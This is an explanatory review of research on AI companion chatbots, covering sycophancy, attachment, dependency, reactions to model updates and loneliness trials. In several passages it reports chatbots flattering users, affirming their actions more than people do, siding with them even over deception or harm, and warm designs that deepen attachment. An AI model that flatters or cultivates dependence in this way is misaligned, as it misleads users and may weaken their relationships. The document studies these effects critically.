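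A 23-year-old woman now goes to her AI first when she needs emotional support, and has become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim", though she didn't consider the change a serious problem. If she still spends every evening with him, a survey of social time like the one in the three-week trial would not show that she confides in him less.

One participant, a 23-year-old woman who used Claude and Gemini, thought that continued contact with people protected her. She said that an AI relationship may raise a person's standards slightly, but that spending time with both AI and people gives a clearer sense of what people can realistically do. This is plausible, because seeing friends reminds her how patient people normally are. But Ibrahim and colleagues' trial doesn't particularly support her view, because people with strong social networks responded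 much like the rest on the primary outcomes.

These interviews can't show how much of the change the AI caused. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study turned to her companion while her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. If she had later found him disappointing, the AI might have had nothing to do with it. Participants were also mostly talking about future partners, and people don't always choose partners by the standards they describe. For example, a man who says he wants obedience may fall in love with someone who often argues with him.

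Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, which would explain why the same technology might help one user and harm another. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI, for more than 62 hours in total. If they are right, a woman who is content with her boyfriend might lose nothing, while one who already resents hers might resent him more. An average across both would understate the harm to the second. But a relationship that is going badly often gets worse without any AI, so interviews alone can't show that the companion amplified anything. Researchers would need to measure how people felt about their partners, then give a companion to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

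### The case for friction

Some psychologists think that the effort of dealing with other people has value of its own. In 2026, Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published a commentary in *Science* called *In Defense of Social Friction*, where friction means the disagreements, misunderstandings and demands that make people harder to deal with than a chatbot. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry says that people encounter more subtle flattery the longer they work with a chatbot, and that this flattery makes them feel good.

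One argument for friction between friends is that people are often wrong about their own quarrels, and a friend who objects gives them a chance to find out. Having to explain themselves also makes them consider how things look to somebody else. A chatbot that agrees at once makes them feel understood but removes this chance to learn. If they then come to see a friend's objections as a fault in the friend, they will avoid the person most likely to correct them.

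The best evidence for part of this argument comes from Cheng (2026), which found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did when asked for personal advice. In experiments where participants discussed conflicts from their own lives, sycophantic AI left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to Neuroscience News, the research covered 11 leading models and used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models sided with users even in cases involving deception or harm.

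This could be true even though, in Ibrahim and colleagues' additional experiment, sycophantic AI didn't increase blame or make people less willing to see the other side. A man can understand why his sister is angry, put no extra blame on her, and still decide that he has nothing to apologize for.

Friction might also keep people in practice at looking after others. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that after months of her AI companion validating her feelings, she found it hard to comfort anyone else. Her friends might then find her less satisfying to talk to, even if they don't use AI themselves. But she also said the companion had taught her to pause before reacting, and that she had become more patient when other people lost their temper.

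The argument is easy to overstate, because people learn nothing from a lot of friction. The girlfriend who objected to her boyfriend talking to anyone was difficult, but he was better off without that. Friction is worth having when it shows a person that he is mistaken or that someone else needs something, which a boyfriend's failure to listen does not do.

The main comparison in the three-week trial tests the effect of adding agreement, not the value of friction, because the neutral chatbot didn't offer much resistance either. Comparing the challenging and neutral versions would come closer to testing friction, but the result would be hard to interpret. If users of the challenging version became happier with their friends, they might have learned something from the arguments, or their friends might have seemed kind compared with a chatbot that kept finding fault with their views for three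 weeks.

A less flattering chatbot might be just as easy to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an AI with a long memory and access to a man's messages could make him feel understood without agreeing with him. It would already know about his divorce, his job and the argument last Christmas. Even if it told him frankly that he had treated his brother badly, he might still find it tedious to explain the whole story to a friend.

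## Attachment that grows while enjoyment fades

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who used the flattering chatbot felt better understood by it as the weeks passed. Feeling understood makes people fond of a friend, and it may make some of them fond of a chatbot. They may then keep returning to it instead of spending time with other people, even when they no longer enjoy it much.

### From television hosts to chatbots

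In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television audiences came to feel that they knew performers personally. A host looked into the camera, chatted as if to a friend and came back at the same hour every week. Horton and Wohl called this bond a para-social relationship. Their examples included *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio program in which an unnamed woman spoke to each male listener as if he were her sweetheart. They thought such bonds were pathological only when they replaced ordinary social life.

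The performer didn't know a particular listener existed, and the listener had no say in the conversation. A chatbot responds to what this user has written, and if it has a memory, it can ask on Thursday how Tuesday's interview went. The user can confess something and get a sympathetic answer. That probably matters a lot. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which closeness to a chatbot tended to come from feeling understood and validated. But somebody else still controls the relationship, as in 1956, and a company can change the character overnight without giving the user a say.

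People seem to hold back at first when they know they are talking to software. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in text conversations designed to bring strangers closer. In emotional conversations, the AI produced more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labeled it as human. Users of companion apps know they are talking to software. Over a month, they might become less reserved, or the novelty might wear off.

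### Wanting and liking

People usually want what they like, but they can have one feeling without the other. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats still licked their lips when they tasted sugar, but they would not go and get it. Berridge and Robinson argued that addiction is roughly the reverse. Repeated use of a drug makes the brain respond increasingly strongly to anything that signals the drug, while the pleasure stays the same or falls.

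Opponent-process theory, which the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit set out in 1974, gives another reason this might happen. They proposed that each pleasure sets off an opposing reaction that gets stronger with repetition, so the pleasure shrinks and going without it feels worse. If companions worked this way, withdrawal would make a user's evenings without one less pleasant, even if he never compared the AI with anybody.

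### Setting the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether wanting and liking diverge in chatbot users. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They wanted to vary relationship-seeking behavior, the ways an AI invites a bond. In their trial, the AI did this by joking, claiming to have feelings and a past, gradually revealing more about itself and showing investment in the user.

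The obvious method is to instruct the chatbot to be warmer or colder, but a participant could undo the instruction by asking a formal chatbot to talk like a close friend. When the researchers simulated such requests, the behavior of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. So they used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

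h′ = h + λv

h is the model's activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and added the vector at layer 31. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it is very warm and personal, and at λ = −1, which subtracts the vector, it is cold and formal.

To find v, the researchers assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. In a check with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and it remained coherent. Simulated requests to change its style now had little effect on it.

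The vector also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore also got a more flattering one, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person's dose (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), whether they discussed their own lives and feelings or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between them, so any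 difference in their results could come from the kind of people who sign up for a month.

### Four weeks of conversations

After the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points.

That percentage makes the loss of enjoyment sound larger than it was. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. First impressions, which companies commonly use as a training signal, thus overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later. But at this rate, growing bored with a companion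 would do little to reduce its contrast with ordinary life. The earlier example of the evening worth 5 assumed that every session with a companion stays at 10, and a loss of 3 points in 100 would barely change the result.

Attachment rose over the same month. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and somewhat faster at higher doses, although the evidence for the faster rise is borderline (p = 0.045).

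Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. On the first three Fridays, they answered the same question knowing that the chatbot would be back on Monday. The rise may therefore reflect how people feel about endings more than a bond that deepened week by week. The 6-point difference is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to doses and all faced the same ending.

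As a friendship deepens, people usually feel increasingly understood. In Kirk's trial, people felt 10 points better understood by relationship-seeking AI on average, but the feeling declined in all conditions, by 1.7 points a week, and faster at higher doses. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, it increased. The trials used different models and topics (half of Kirk's participants debated politics), and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Neither trend is yet a safe guide to how companions in general affect people.

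People who talked about their own lives came to depend on the chatbot more than those who talked about politics. Their reliance, which included wishing they could bring it their problems between sessions, was 7 points higher in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Memory made surprisingly little difference. Even when the chatbot had no memory, people thought the warmer versions remembered more about them.

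Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at λ = 1, perhaps because too much warmth from software makes people uneasy. The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat higher or lower. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was at about 0.28 on the same scale. If newer models score higher, they may be close to the dose that makes people most attached. Users' dislike of excessive warmth wouldn't stop a company from reaching that dose, because it is also the one they enjoy most.

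### Saying goodbye

Reporting sadness takes little effort, so the researchers also tested whether participants would spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish at once for the same pay. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, compared with about 28% after a single session. Those who said goodbye in the month-long trial were also sadder about the end than those who left, at 66 points against 36.

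Some of the people who said goodbye to the AI were probably just being polite, as people are when they thank a chatbot. Politeness alone doesn't obviously explain why goodbyes were more common after a month, but that comparison wasn't randomized. Across the randomly assigned levels of relationship-seeking, goodbyes were most frequent with moderately relationship-seeking AI but also fairly frequent with the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ significantly overall. People are unlikely to say goodbye out of attachment to a chatbot that has been curt for a month, and 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at each of the other levels.

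The results on future plans are firmer. After a month, people who used relationship-seeking AI were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future than people who used relationship-avoiding AI. Those who had discussed their own lives were 7.5 points more inclined than those who had discussed politics. Both comparisons were randomized. Among people who had only a single session, neither effect was clear a month later.

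Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking (the ratings after each session) and wanting (the sadness on Fridays) rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting went up | Wanting went down |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking went up** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking went down** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% as showing signals of dependency. The figure alone is weak evidence of dependency, because any rise or fall counted, however small. If each trend had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, 25% of people would have been in that group by chance.

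The comparisons between randomized groups are more informative. Roughly 25% of people given relationship-seeking AI showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those given relationship-avoiding AI, or one extra case for every 23 people. Most people who showed it with relationship-seeking AI would presumably have shown it with relationship-avoiding AI too. The gap was larger for people who had emotional conversations with relationship-seeking AI, the combination most like a real companion. Roughly 27% of them showed the pattern, compared with 18% of people who debated politics with relationship-avoiding AI, or one extra case for every 11 people. An effect of that size would matter in a product with millions of users if the pattern leads to dependence, but four weeks is too short to tell whether it does.

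### No better, and no worse

The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combination of well-being, anxiety and depression. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These versions did put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Couples also become closer as their first excitement fades, so a growing attachment would be no cause for alarm if people were getting something valuable from these conversations.

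These narrow intervals are evidence against harm as much as against benefit, at least for an average person talking for ten minutes a day. People who talked about their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were about level with people who had only one session, while the politics group was better off. That would mean emotional conversation failed to help people rather than harmed them, but this comparison wasn't randomized either. Trials that focus on loneliness have had more varied results.

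The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of their friends, so the trial can't show whether attachment to an AI lowers people's opinion of others. But people with relationship-seeking AI answered 14 points closer to "friend" when asked whether they saw the chatbot more as a tool or a friend, one of the largest effects in the trial. In the experiments with drinks and pictures of birds, contrast was strongest between things that people put in the same category. A chatbot that invites friendship may therefore make comparison with friends more likely, whether or not the user's enjoyment of it grows.

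### When a company changes the companion

Some of the most vivid evidence of attachment is how people react to losing a chatbot they knew. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic roleplay from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic, and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it in February 2026.

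*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after it. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

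The timing of the updates is useful evidence because users didn't choose them and their moods didn't cause them. But any unpopular change draws angry people to a forum, including some who had never posted before, so a jump in negative posts can overstate how many users were upset. Newspaper subscribers would also complain if their paper dropped the crossword, but they would be less likely to say it had become someone else, so that kind of language is better evidence of attachment than the percentages. The grief also seems to be more than a passing reaction to two updates. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues sorted the top posts in the forum they studied, which is for people with AI partners, coping with model updates and loss was one of six main themes.

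None of this proves that other people come to seem worse by comparison, though according to Boles, some users felt closer to their companion than to most people. Those users may have had few close friends to begin with, and De Freitas says he can't tell how much of the effect comes from such differences between users and how much from the design of the apps. He doesn't think attachment is a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

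Other researchers see addiction in the same events. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger of Replika users to withdrawal, while acknowledging that it may not be clinically diagnosable. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of addiction because people also feel distress, longing and anger when a spouse dies.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

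Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They found that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the evidence does not yet establish attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct behavioral addiction.

In classic attachment theory, which psychologists developed by studying children and their parents, a bond is an attachment only if it serves four functions. Even Kirk's trial, which is stronger than most research in this area, provides evidence on only two.

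| Function of an attachment figure | Evidence from Kirk and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|
| The person wants to stay close to it | Relationship-seeking AI increased reliance and the wish for AI companionship later |
| The person turns to it when distressed | None, because the researchers set the timetable |
| It gives the person the confidence to explore | None |
| Separation from it causes distress | More sadness with relationship-seeking AI, though the rise over time came mostly in the last week |

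Addiction requires that a person lose control over use, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite harm. This trial paid people to talk for ten minutes a day, so it couldn't detect a loss of control. It also found no decline in health from relationship-seeking AI, so it didn't show people continuing despite harm to their health.

The review's list of studies is not exhaustive, and the records of its original search no longer exist, so other researchers can't fully retrace the selection. Also, twelve studies can fail to establish something without refuting it. But two other reviews describe the evidence similarly. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although many researchers write as if there were. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported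 findings*, graded 22 empirical studies of dependence and related problems, and rated 16 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate.

The evidence for addiction comes mostly from heavy users' own accounts. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, some describe a chatbot that dominates their thoughts, failed attempts to quit, and distress when they can't get access. The most common type was escapist roleplay, in which users sometimes preferred the invented world to their actual lives, which is very close to comparison harm. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioral addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations and doesn't measure how often this happens.

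These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a few people may be addicted while the typical user has only a mild habit. A study of one group would be weak evidence about the other. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports on research consistent with a mild habit, in which users' bonds rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotion.

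Whether a user is described as addicted or attached affects how others try to help him. Helping someone with an addiction often means getting him to stop. But if he is attached to the companion as he would be to a partner, suddenly taking it away could itself hurt him.

### Evidence that would settle it

Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed a questionnaire through five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Higher scores were associated with loneliness, social anxiety and anxious attachment, but also with positive well-being, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. The questionnaire also doesn't measure how people behave when upset.

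An experiment could test whether users are attached to their companions. Attachment is a bond with one particular figure, so a frightened child wants his mother and won't settle for a kind stranger. Researchers could recruit people who have used the same companion for at least six months and have them give a speech in front of unfriendly judges. Afterwards, a randomly chosen third would talk to their own companion, a third to an unfamiliar but equally warm chatbot, and a third to nobody. If their own companion calmed people no better than the unfamiliar one, they would be enjoying warm conversation but not relying on an attachment figure. To test whether the companion also gives people the confidence to explore, researchers could let them choose between an easy task and a hard one, with or without the companion at hand.

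To test for addiction, researchers could pay heavy users of companions to stay away for two weeks, and record how many wanted the money but failed. Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants for the same length of time, but most of them used AI for practical tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether companion users are addicted. The new trial would also have to record what participants did with their time, because someone who returns for lack of anyone else to talk to may just be lonely, rather than have lost control.

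Researchers need a better measure of wanting than sadness on a Friday. Participants in Kirk's trial earned £12 an hour, so we can't tell from their attendance how much they wanted to talk. Researchers could stop paying after a month and see who comes back, or ask people to do tedious work for each extra session. If people work harder for sessions they enjoy less, wanting and liking have diverged.

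Finally, before the last week, researchers could tell a random half of participants that they will keep the chatbot for another six months. If sadness rises in both halves, the bond was probably growing from week to week, but probably not if sadness rises only among those about to lose the chatbot.

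## Effects on loneliness, well-being and time with others

People who miss their chatbot, or find their friends a little duller than they used to, may still be better off for having talked to it. It may have helped them through a divorce or kept them company on evenings they would have spent alone. Studies of whether chatbots leave people better or worse off overall mostly measure loneliness, and their results conflict. In 2026, one team published experiments under the title *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, while another reported that personal conversations with AI had made French adults lonelier on average.

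### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly, and that YouTube, video games and social media did little. In one experiment, the companion reduced loneliness over a week. User reviews of companion apps also suggested that the apps eased loneliness.

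The comparison with YouTube is fair, because many lonely people could watch a video late at night but couldn't call a friend. Participants could probably guess that the researchers expected a companion to help, which may have inflated the benefit. Most of these results concern how people felt soon after a conversation, and that relief can be real without changing much else. Suppose a daily chat lowers someone's loneliness by 5 points out of 100 for an hour. A survey straight afterwards would show the full 5 points. Over a week with 112 waking hours, 7 hours of relief lower the average by only 0.3 points, which a survey about the whole week would hardly detect.

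### Trials lasting two to four weeks

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-year university students texted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, negative moods eased straight after texting with either Sam or a student. By the end of the two weeks, only those who had texted with a student were less lonely, and Sam's users were as lonely as the journal writers.

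Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did, so a lack of empathy can't explain the result. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but texting a fellow student may also have helped because the student was a potential friend, and the trial didn't separate the two explanations.

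Another theory is that the medium is the problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer argues that chatbots have all the flaws of typed conversation and are also too agreeable. Typing alone can't be the problem in Li's trial, because the students who became less lonely were typing too.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to text with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They also found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Among the Replika users, those who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their social lives. Guingrich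 and Graziano say this may be cause for concern. But this impact score reflected only the size of the impact, not its direction, so someone who said Replika had greatly helped his friendships got the same score as someone who said it had greatly harmed his.

Both trials were small, with 90 to 100 people in each group. Trials of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and usually miss much smaller ones. These two are good evidence that using a chatbot for a few weeks doesn't transform the average person's social life, but only weak evidence that it has no effect.

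In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. There was no group without a chatbot. Neither the mode of conversation nor the type of topic had a significant effect on loneliness or on time with other people. An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that voice users ended up less lonely than text users, but the revised analysis does not support this.

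People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and socialized less, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their loneliness and socializing at the start. This result is correlational because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Someone whose girlfriend left him in the second week, for example, may have talked longer because he was lonely.

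### The French trial

The largest trial is reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). Half the participants had to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the comparison group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person. On average, the AI group still rated the conversations as pleasant.

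The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a trial this big can detect very small ones. If nearly all the participants answered the final survey, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the researchers expected to be able to detect a difference of 0.06. At that size, about 52% of the AI group would be lonelier than the average person in the comparison group, instead of 50%. So the trial is strong evidence that the average person became somewhat lonelier, but the large number of participants doesn't mean the effect was large.

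The effect on people who followed the instructions is probably larger than the average effect. The planned analysis counts everyone assigned to talk to an AI, including those who never did. If the assignment changed the behavior of only half the group, and only those people were affected, an average effect of 0.06 would mean an effect of 0.12 for them. Participants counted the days on which they had a conversation, and the researchers never saw the conversations. The researchers do report that the assignment substantially increased social and emotional use of AI.

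A bigger problem is that the comparison group had no similar task. Describing one's worries every day for a month might lower a person's mood even if they did it in a diary. The researchers anticipated this in their plan, which sets out a rumination hypothesis, in which daily conversations keep people's attention on their problems, and a substitution hypothesis, in which AI replaces human company. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave someone less inclined to go out. A third group that wrote about the same subjects without AI would have helped show how much of the harm came from the chatbot.

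### Giving up AI for two weeks

In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after that group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, but their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly more than the one-day group's.

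When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% described improvements and 42% described little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would normally have got from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. The extra socializing doesn't seem to have replaced work, since working hours hardly changed.

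Blocking software enforced the break in people's web browsers, and the researchers checked for ChatGPT messages from other devices. Of those in the two-week group who finished the trial, about 81% complied fully. But people in this group knew they were giving something up, so some may have made a special effort to see others. They could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with about $6 for the one-day group, and 86% of them finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the difference in dropout and got similar results, but no adjustment can fully account for unknown reasons for leaving.

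The benefit was greater for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it was unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. This is some reason to think that habits matter more than the amount of time spent each day. A man who has asked ChatGPT for advice for three years may no longer think of asking his father, even if each question takes him only a minute.

### A year of surveys

Trials rarely last longer than a month, so evidence about longer use comes from people who chose it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. At least one survey was completed by 2,149 people, and all four by 979, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At any one time, 26%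 to 30% used chatbots socially, for instance for advice about life decisions or to have someone to talk to.

Repeated surveys let researchers check whether isolation or chatbot use changes first. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Isolation and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other. But average use didn't change significantly over the year, so this cycle wasn't rapidly increasing use for the typical participant.

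The evidence that chatbots increase loneliness is weaker than the evidence that lonely people turn to them. Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation, but they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still increased their chatbot use, but that use no longer predicted a later drop in connection. The broader measure may change too slowly to show an effect within four months, or the first result may have been a fluke. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution. They accounted for events such as breakups and moves, but a slowly worsening depression could still lead someone to use a chatbot more in March and feel more isolated in July.

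### Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and analyzed chats donated by 237 of them. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, especially if they used them intensively or shared a lot about themselves in chats. But in general, more intensive use went with higher well-being. One reason may be that the researchers measured intensity partly by how proud people were of using chatbots, and someone who is cheerful about everything would score high on both pride and well-being.

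Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot. Companionship was linked to lower well-being under either definition, and also when the researchers classified the donated chats, so the link is unlikely to result from the wording of one question. But unhappy people may seek more companionship, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the link doesn't show that companionship lowered anyone's well-being.

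People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship. Using it this way was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether people had many close relationships or few.

In the paper's regression, more intense use went with higher well-being, most strongly among people with small social networks, although Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that intense use in this group went with poor well-being. For each standard deviation of extra intensity, well-being was 0.25 higher for someone with an average-sized network, 0.36 higher for someone with a network one standard deviation smaller, and 0.14 higher for someone with a network one standard deviation larger. People with small networks were still unhappier overall.

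In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same Stanford team later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. Because these answers all came from the same survey, they don't show which came first. How intensively people used chatbots at the first survey had no significant direct link with their well-being at the second (coefficient −0.03, p = 0.51), and only a small indirect link through continued use (−0.03).

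### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after each user first posted in a Replika forum. The study covered nearly 2,000 users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Afterwards, the users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who didn't use Replika. They also wrote more about relationships.

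The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and Reddit users who posted about neither. They matched people by how much they posted, which words they used and how often their earlier posts showed signs of distress. Then they subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If the share of posts that sounded lonely rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

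This removes any trend that affects both groups, but not the effect of a private crisis that leads someone to Replika. In interviews with 18 users of AI companions, people often said they had turned to one when they were lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. If a man's wife leaves him in May and he joins a Replika forum in June, his posts will become sadder whether or not Replika harms him, and nothing he wrote before May would help the researchers find a suitable match.

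People may also start using Replika long before they first post about it in a forum. The researchers identified users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, which includes the month when Luka removed erotic roleplay from the app. Some people may have used Replika happily for a year and joined the forum only to mourn that change. The study is therefore better evidence that Replika users often go through bad times than that Replika causes them.

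### Why the results differ

The table compares the six trials. De Freitas and colleagues ran several experiments, and the row describes them together.

| Trial | Participants and length | Compared with | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults, from one conversation to a week | Other activities, such as YouTube | Lower |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, two weeks | A one-sentence journal | No clear difference |
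| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, three weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, four weeks | Carrying on as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | Two weeks without AI | Higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the comparison groups did instead. A companion can be better for a lonely person than watching YouTube but worse than the phone call he would otherwise have made to his sister. Trials that compare two chatbots can't reveal a harm that both cause, so Kirk and colleagues' finding that a warmer chatbot was no worse for health than a colder one doesn't contradict the French result.

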